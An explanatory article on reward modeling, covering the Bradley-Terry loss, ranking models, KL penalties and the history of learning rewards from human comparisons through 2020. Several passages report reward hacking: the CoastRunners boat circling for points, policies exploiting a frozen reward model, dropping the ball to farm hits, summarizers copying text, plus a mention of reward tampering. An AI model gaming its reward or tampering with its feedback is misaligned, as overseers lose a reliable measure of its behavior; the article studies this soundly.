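# Reward modeling: learning a reward from human preferences and from existing reward functions

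## What a reward model is and how it is fitted to comparisons

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, trained to give an AI system's behavior a numerical score, with higher scores for better behavior. Most of its training data are comparisons, each a judgment that one of two attempts is better. Developers then train the AI system to earn high scores, so that a person doesn't have to judge every attempt. The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

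The formula that links scores to comparisons is much older than the neural networks. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

### Learning from a reward, and what to do without one

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. A reward function assigns a number to what the system does. The training algorithm lets the policy act, computes the reward, and shifts the policy toward the actions that received higher rewards. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the situation and the whole response y as the action. The policy is then the language model itself, written π(y | x), the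 probability that it produces response y to prompt x.

A video game keeps score, so its reward function comes with the task, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often leads to behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People could show the robot what to do instead, but they can't demonstrate every behavior, especially if the robot has many joints and a body unlike theirs. They can still tell a clean table from a dirty one, and the paper's method is designed for tasks like this, where people can recognize the desired behavior without being able to specify or perform it.

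A reward model learns from a small sample of human judgments and then scores the remaining attempts. Paying a person to act as the reward function and score every attempt would be prohibitively expensive, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and the answers were equally useful for learning. For text, Liu and colleagues observe that comparing two candidate responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the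 user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice or how much better the chosen response was.

### From latent strengths to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model turns such records into scores. Suppose that two responses, A and B, have latent strengths a and b, positive numbers that nobody observes directly. The model assumes that a rater prefers A with probability

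P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

A response three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so it is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r, with a = e^r(A) and b = e^r(B):

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^r(A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

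Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

The logistic curve also follows exactly if each response's appeal at a given moment is its score plus random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the rater picks the response that appeals more. The noise covers both slips of attention and real disagreement between raters, and the model does not separate them.

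Reward modeling fits a single function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. In a tournament, a statistician can instead estimate a separate strength for each player from that player's results. Separate estimates would be useless for training a language model, because the responses that need scores do not exist yet. As Fang and colleagues point out, a shared function gives predictions for responses that no rater has seen.

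To fit the function, developers look for the network weights under which the observed choices are most probable. In practice they minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. For one comparison, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where log is the natural logarithm. Take a reward model that gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 75% of the time. If the rater does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39. Training then adjusts the weights to widen or narrow the gap, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen: 0.25 after the agreement and 0.75 after the disagreement. A confident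 mistake costs more. With a gap of 3 in the wrong direction the loss is 3.05.

If many raters judge the same pair and three quarters of them choose A, the two forces balance at a gap of 1.1. The average loss there is 0.56, and it cannot reach zero while raters disagree. The fitted gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose A, not how much better any one of them thinks A is.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Some developers have tried to include the strength of each preference. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in the loss for Llama 2, so that pairs in which raters saw a large contrast needed a larger score gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns,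 and most practitioners use only which response raters preferred.

### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 give the same 75% prediction and the same losses as 2.0 and 0.9. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences.

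A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within each prompt cannot show that a response scoring 2.0 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1.0 on another. Developers usually fix the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

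Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predicted preference. Doubling 2.0 and 0.9 widens the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 and raises the predicted preference from 75% to 90%, although the order of the two responses stays the same. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the order right, and that other training objectives can do this too. Whether order is enough depends on how developers use the scores.

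The Bradley-Terry model is in any case an approximation, and it breaks down where preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Rankings of more than two responses

A rater who has read one prompt can often rank several responses to it with little extra effort. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same scores to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices from the top. The rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available. For three responses ranked A, B, C:

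P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

If C has a score of 0 and A and B keep their scores of 2.0 and 0.9, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.71, so the model assigns this ranking a probability of 48%. With only two responses, there is just one factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The extension also assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available.

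Developers can fit this probability directly or split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes both options for data that follow the Plackett-Luce model with a linear reward function. In this setting, both estimates converge, and fitting the full ranking uses a large dataset more efficiently.

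Splitting a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all about the same prompt and strongly correlated. Lambert warns that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle these pairs into the dataset as though they were independent. To prevent this, developers usually process all pairs from one prompt together and average their losses, so that a prompt with many responses does not outweigh the others.

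### A language model that outputs one number

The mathematics doesn't require a particular kind of network, but the standard choice for text is a modified language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Its final layer normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, producing one number for the whole response.

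Developers apply the new layer to the last token's hidden state. A model of this type computes each hidden state only from the text up to that point, so only the last one draws on the complete prompt and response. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the new layer adds only 4,096 weights to the existing seven billion or so, one for each number in the hidden state.

For every comparison, the training program runs the prompt through the network twice, once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one, and computes the loss from the difference between the two scores. It then adjusts the weights of the entire network, not just those of the new layer. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to write summaries, so the network did not have to learn what a summary is from the comparisons. According to Lambert, most practitioners go through the comparisons only once, because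 further passes lead to overfitting.

Scalar reward models are one of the two main types in use in 2026. *RRC* (2026), a paper on deriving rewards from written judgments, discusses them alongside the other type, generative reward models, in which a language model writes an assessment and a program extracts the reward from it.

### Testing and using the finished model

Developers usually test a reward model first by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose, measured on comparisons kept out of training. Guessing gets 50%, and the highest accuracy achievable in practice is well below 100% because raters disagree with one another. When Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward model with 6.7 billion weights on summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training, it matched the raters' choices 66.5% of the time, and the raters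 matched each other 66.9% of the time. An accuracy of 66% can therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset but poor on another where raters agree more often. Held-out accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a predicted probability of 51% for the chosen response counts as much as one of 99%.

A finished reward model can improve a system's output in two ways. The first is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and each answer takes n times as much compute to generate. Only the order of the scores matters here, so Sun and Shen's criterion is sufficient.

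Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores the complete response, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most of the computation happens during training. Stiennon and colleagues report about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) for their 6.7-billion-weight model. After training, the policy generates only one response per prompt.

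Developers seldom let the policy pursue the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

The fraction is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response scores 2.0, training has made it 20 times as probable, and β is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 and the policy receives 1.7. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the trained policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's.

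According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. As the outputs move further from that training data, the scores become less reliable, until overoptimization sets in and higher scores go with worse behavior.

With the penalty, the best policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores still doesn't change the best policy.

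Best-of-n sampling also moves the outputs away from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the size of this shift as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. The outputs therefore stay fairly close to the starting model's even with a very large number of samples.

### Four uses of an existing reward function

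Much of the research on reward models relies on a reward function that already exists, such as a game score, a program that checks answers or another reward model. This function can stand in for the human rater, as when Christiano and colleagues had a program choose whichever video clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. It can also label answers right or wrong for training. Developers can then train a reward model to predict the label or, as Lambert describes, pair a right answer with a wrong one and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. In experiments, it can define what counts as good, and Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model this way to measure the errors of smaller ones. Finally, it can serve as the reward for training the policy directly, with no learned model in between.

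## Before 2019: from inferred goals to compared video clips

A task's existing reward function can reward the wrong behavior. In 2016 OpenAI added CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, to an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the developers had still expected the score to reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the policy they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the policy scored 20% higher on average than human players.

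The problem was the points for targets, not the training algorithm. These points are a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make the final goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best, as DeepMind (2020) points out. They are safe if the boat gains reward for progress and loses the same amount when it loses ground, because circling then earns nothing. But in the lagoon, the boat earned points for the targets again on every lap.

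OpenAI suggested having the policy imitate people, having people judge its behavior, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. By then, researchers had been working on imitation and human feedback for years.

### Demonstrations, approval and rankings

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behavior and looks for the reward function they are maximizing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behavior is already optimal. Many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed behavior as widely as possible from worse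 alternatives.

A later version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for imperfect demonstrations. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its central assumption as

P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

where τ is one complete course of behavior, R(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all the courses of behavior that were possible. With only two possibilities, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A demonstration is therefore like a comparison in which the person's own behavior beat everything else they could have done.

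The person has to be able to perform the task, though, and demonstrating it can be a slow way to convey what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. Asking for it is much easier than making it at eight for several days in a row.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that required only that a person watch a program and judge its actions. The trainer pressed one key to approve of what the program had just done and another to disapprove. A linear model learned to predict this feedback for any action in any situation, and the program took the action with the highest prediction. Reinforcement learning usually adds up expected rewards over the future,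 but TAMER used only the predicted feedback for the immediate action, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the action's later effects.

Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris. By the third game, these programs cleared 66 lines on average, while the best of the four other learning methods in Knox and Stone's table cleared about five. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further.

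Faster tasks needed a correction for human reaction time. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up momentum. The program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread each key press over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

The trainer in such a system has to work out which actions will pay off later, which is often the hardest part of the task. The trainer's standards may also rise as the program improves, so that an action which earned approval early on earns none later, as Knox and Stone suspected. Comparisons are less affected by this drift because the rater judges both candidates by the same standard. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, add that people find it hard to say whether a single movement of a many-jointed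 robot is good, but can judge the outcome of a longer stretch of movement.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) therefore used rankings in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot showed an expert its latest policy, and the expert ranked it against earlier ones. A program then fitted an estimate of policy quality to the rankings and used it to find the next policy to show. The researchers tested this method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), they gave swarm robotics as an example of a field where an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the target behavior but can often still rank what the robots do.

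Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli collected comparisons of short stretches of behavior. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's method assumed that reward measures closeness to an unknown target policy. The experiments used simulated raters whose answers came from the same statistical model that the method assumed, so it remained unclear whether the method would work with people. Both Wilson's group and Akrour's relied on hand-written features, and the continuous tasks of Akrour's group had only four degrees of freedom.

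### Three processes running at once

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to make the approach work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. They used clips of one to two seconds instead of complete demonstrations, which let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times as much human time.

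Their system ran three processes side by side, with none waiting for the others to finish:

- The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
- A second program picked pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to a rater.
- A third fitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and passed the updated model back to the policy's training.

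The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say they couldn't tell, and the system then dropped the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

The reward model assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards:

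P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where R = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(o_k, a_k)

Here o is what the policy observes at each of the k steps in the clip, and a is the action it takes. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with sums of rewards in place of single scores, so judgments of whole clips can train a function that rewards individual steps.

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula to allow for raters' mistakes. In the plain version, the chance of an error shrinks toward zero as the gap between the clips grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9 × P + 0.05 and keeps it between 5% and 95%. If the reward model favors one clip by a gap of 10 and the rater chooses the other, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but 3 under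 the adjusted one, so a single mistake has much less influence on the model.

They also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their rewards after putting them on a common scale. To choose which pairs of clips to show raters, the program drew about ten candidate pairs for every one it needed, had each model predict the winners, and kept the pairs on which the predictions disagreed most.

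The team wanted the comparisons to be the policy's only source of information about its goal, so they blacked out the score that Atari games display. They also hid the signals that a life or a game had ended, because the end of a game already indicates that something went wrong.

### Results with human and simulated raters

Christiano and colleagues ran most experiments twice, once with people and once with a simulated rater, a program that picked the clip with more of the hidden reward. They also used the hidden reward to measure how well the finished policy did. A simulated rater answers immediately, costs nothing and makes no mistakes, so it shows how much the method can learn from comparisons under ideal conditions. However, it can only be used for tasks that already have a reward function.

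On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though every answer had been generated from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. The comparisons constrain only the total reward for a clip, so the reward model can assign reward to any behavior that high reward typically follows, and the policy is then rewarded earlier.

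On Ant, human answers clearly beat simulated ones. Raters had instructions to prefer an upright robot above everything else, and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but that simple hand-written bonus was less helpful.

The seven Atari games were harder. With only 3,300 comparisons from simulated raters, the policy matched or nearly matched training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert it learned more slowly but eventually came near that level, and in Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a great deal without reaching it. With 5,500 human comparisons, results in most games were similar to those from simulated raters or slightly worse, and often about the same as those from 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to mistakes, disagreement between contractors,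 and uneven working hours, which concentrated the comparisons in a few stages of training.

Two games departed from this pattern. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that tries actions at random rarely does this, so training on the real score made little progress, as did training with a simulated rater. Human raters tended to favor any progress toward overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three to five runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

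The method was designed for goals without a reward function, and for these the researchers made the comparisons themselves. The one-legged hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy learned to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them from about 1,300 comparisons.

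Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that computation for a training run cost about $25. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. Because labor and computation already cost about the same, the team saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

### Which parts of the method mattered

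To find out which parts of the system were necessary, the team removed them one at a time, using simulated raters.

One test used only comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volley went on forever. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, and a reward model fitted to them captured only part of the goal. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, and there it maximized the part that the reward model had learned. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

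In the robot tasks, the team also tried single moments instead of clips, which worked much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips helped the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand any clip, however short, and beyond that point the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which this proportion held.

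In another test, the simulated rater reported each clip's true total reward instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though a number contains more information than a choice between two clips. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, so the exact values are harder to predict than which of two totals is larger. In the Atari games, the team had clipped the rewards so that, in effect, only their sign mattered, and neither form of feedback was consistently better.

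Choosing pairs by disagreement was the weakest part of the design, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped both the ensemble and the selection rule in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), after finding that they brought no improvement and slowed training.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues addressed two limits of learning from comparisons alone. A policy that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They therefore trained the policy to imitate an expert game tester before collecting any comparisons. In some experiments, they also paired clips of the expert with clips of the policy playing right after this training, and labeled the expert's clip as better. This added two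 comparisons without a rater's help for each pair that a rater judged at the start.

They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons. About 1,000 were enough to beat pure imitation in seven games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but they hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly and the policy would have learned to play better without them.

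The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also made a large difference. Using comparisons alone and a simulated rater, Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in BeamRider, while Christiano and colleagues had scored 0 in Enduro and 10,000 in BeamRider. A low score with a learned reward therefore doesn't show that the reward model is bad, because the policy may have failed to maximize a good one.

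To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true score over the same stretches of play. For reward models trained by a simulated rater, the two generally agreed well, especially over long stretches. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the simulated rater would declare a winner between nearly identical clips that differed by a single point. The reward model got many of these pairs wrong, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. But it had learned to recognize important events such as crashes, and the policy trained on it played well.

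Comparisons conveyed the size of rewards poorly. A simulated rater prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10, and prefers a clip worth 100 in exactly the same way. The reward model can learn the difference only if the training data happens to include other pairs with rewards in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this was one reason the policy never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface and kept shooting at enemies.

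Human raters did better than simulated ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes explain part of this. The raters gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to simulated answers, results were hardly worse in most games but much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

The raters had also taught the policy a goal that differed from the game's. In Pong and Breakout they favored clips in which the paddle hit the ball over clips in which the player scored, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which didn't lower the game score, and the policy became passive. Hints from raters had helped in Enduro the year before, where every step toward overtaking also served the real goal. In Pong, hitting the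 ball is only a means to scoring, but the policy learned to collect reward for hits even when they didn't help it score.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did this work significantly better than training with continued comparisons, although a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it worked much worse. The predicted reward in those games kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behavior that the reward model scored too highly.

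When raters kept comparing clips during training, the policy exploited errors in the reward model only temporarily. The exploit appeared in the clips, the rater marked it as worse, and the next update of the reward model removed the incentive. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that feedback during training effectively prevents it in Atari games. This correction works only if the rater can recognize the exploit in a clip of under two seconds.

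### The 2018 research agenda

Also in November 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. They considered one system with one user, and left aside the question of whose intentions a system should follow. The proposal assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

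They support the second assumption with problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption can fail, since judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as answering it, unless the system also has to explain its answer.

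Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for results that people can't judge unaided. In this approach, systems trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a system trained on a harder one. Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be far too slow, so assistants would help the user judge by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. Reward modeling would also train the assistants, whose tasks are each simpler than writing a novel. If the user forgets to check some aspect of the book, the writing system may change that aspect in any direction. They also left open whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one level to the next.

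They listed five obstacles: the amount of feedback needed, situations unlike those in the training data, exploitation of the reward, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and policies that fail to maximize a correct reward. They called the exploitation of errors in the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They distinguished it from tampering, which a more accurate reward model would not prevent because the system interferes with the feedback, code or memory that produces its reward.

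Continued feedback worked in Atari, but it is not enough when an outcome is too harmful to allow even once. A rater can mark down a bad clip only after the policy has produced it. That delay is harmless in a video game, but not when a robot injures someone or an assistant sends an email it should not have sent. Leike and colleagues suggested asking people about hypothetical situations and letting the system consult the reward model while planning. Both methods require the reward model to be accurate about behavior that has never occurred.

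They recommended studying these problems on tasks that already have a programmed reward function. Researchers can hide this function from the learning algorithm, use it to simulate the rater, and then compare the learned reward with the hidden one.

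## 2019 to 2023: reward models for summaries and chat assistants

Learning a reward from human preferences was designed for goals that have no reward function. Text was a natural next step, because nobody can program a score for a good summary the way a game designer programs points. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. GPT-2 already wrote fluent English, so the labels were needed only to show which texts people wanted. The four tasks were continuing a book passage in a happy mood, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarizing news articles, and summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit.

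### Summarizers that learned to copy

Reading an article takes much longer than reading a summary of it, so the labelers (the paid raters) chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two. The loss for one such choice is

loss = −log( e^r(x, y_b) / (e^r(x, y_1) + e^r(x, y_2) + e^r(x, y_3) + e^r(x, y_4)) )

where y_b is the chosen text. The fraction is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. If the four scores are 2.0, 0.9, 0 and 0 and the labeler picks the first text, the model had given that choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Training then raises the chosen text's score and lowers the other three, with the strongest push on the runner-up. The labeler never says how the three rejected texts compare with one another, so the loss ignores their order.

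An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently, and their standards shifted as the policy improved. A careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy when most ratings were 7 or 8.

The two style tasks needed few labels. After 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for mood and 86% for description. For mood, the team also had an existing reward function, a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained with this classifier as its reward 77% of the time.

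The summarization policy trained with 60,000 labels mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The policy was selective about what it copied. It opened with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that began with "hi" or a similar preamble. Even so, labelers slightly preferred a summary that repeated the first three sentences of the source to the policy's own.

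Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and found 26 and 29 accurate ones from this policy, against 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. Accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also ranked copied sentences above summaries written by people, and the researchers concluded that some labelers had mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do.

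The labels were also noisy. Two of the researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Measuring accuracy on held-out labels can't reveal a shortcut like this one, because those labels come from the same labelers.

The team blamed part of the problem on how it had collected the data. As in the Atari experiments, labeling, reward modeling and policy training ran at the same time, and the team refitted the reward model 19 times. Collecting fresh labels during training improved the summaries, which labelers preferred to those produced with a fixed dataset in about 65% of cases. But a bug in one process stopped all three, and by the time the labeling company had identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had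 already affected the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains and then collecting a new round of labels.

A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers slept. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced gibberish, but because the KL penalty was reversed too, the policy stayed fluent while it was optimized for the text labelers rated lowest. Their instructions called for very low ratings for sexually explicit text, so by the end of training the policy wrote only sexually explicit text.

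### Closer work with the labelers

A year later, Stiennon's team at OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much stricter data collection. They kept 123,169 posts whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limited the effect of length on quality. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements and drafted instructions. New labelers went through paid training, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then compared two summaries, rating their confidence on a nine-point scale. Between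 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could measure agreement and discuss mistakes.

This produced 64,832 comparisons and took labelers thousands of hours. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

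A majority vote of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team collected only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more of them. The loss can tolerate mistaken labels because correct labels on similar pairs counteract their effect on the scores. Discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still helped, and leaving out labelers who often disagreed with the rest did not improve the model. The loss did not use the confidence ratings.

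To see what limited accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, using eight times as many comparisons would improve accuracy slightly less than making the model four times as large.

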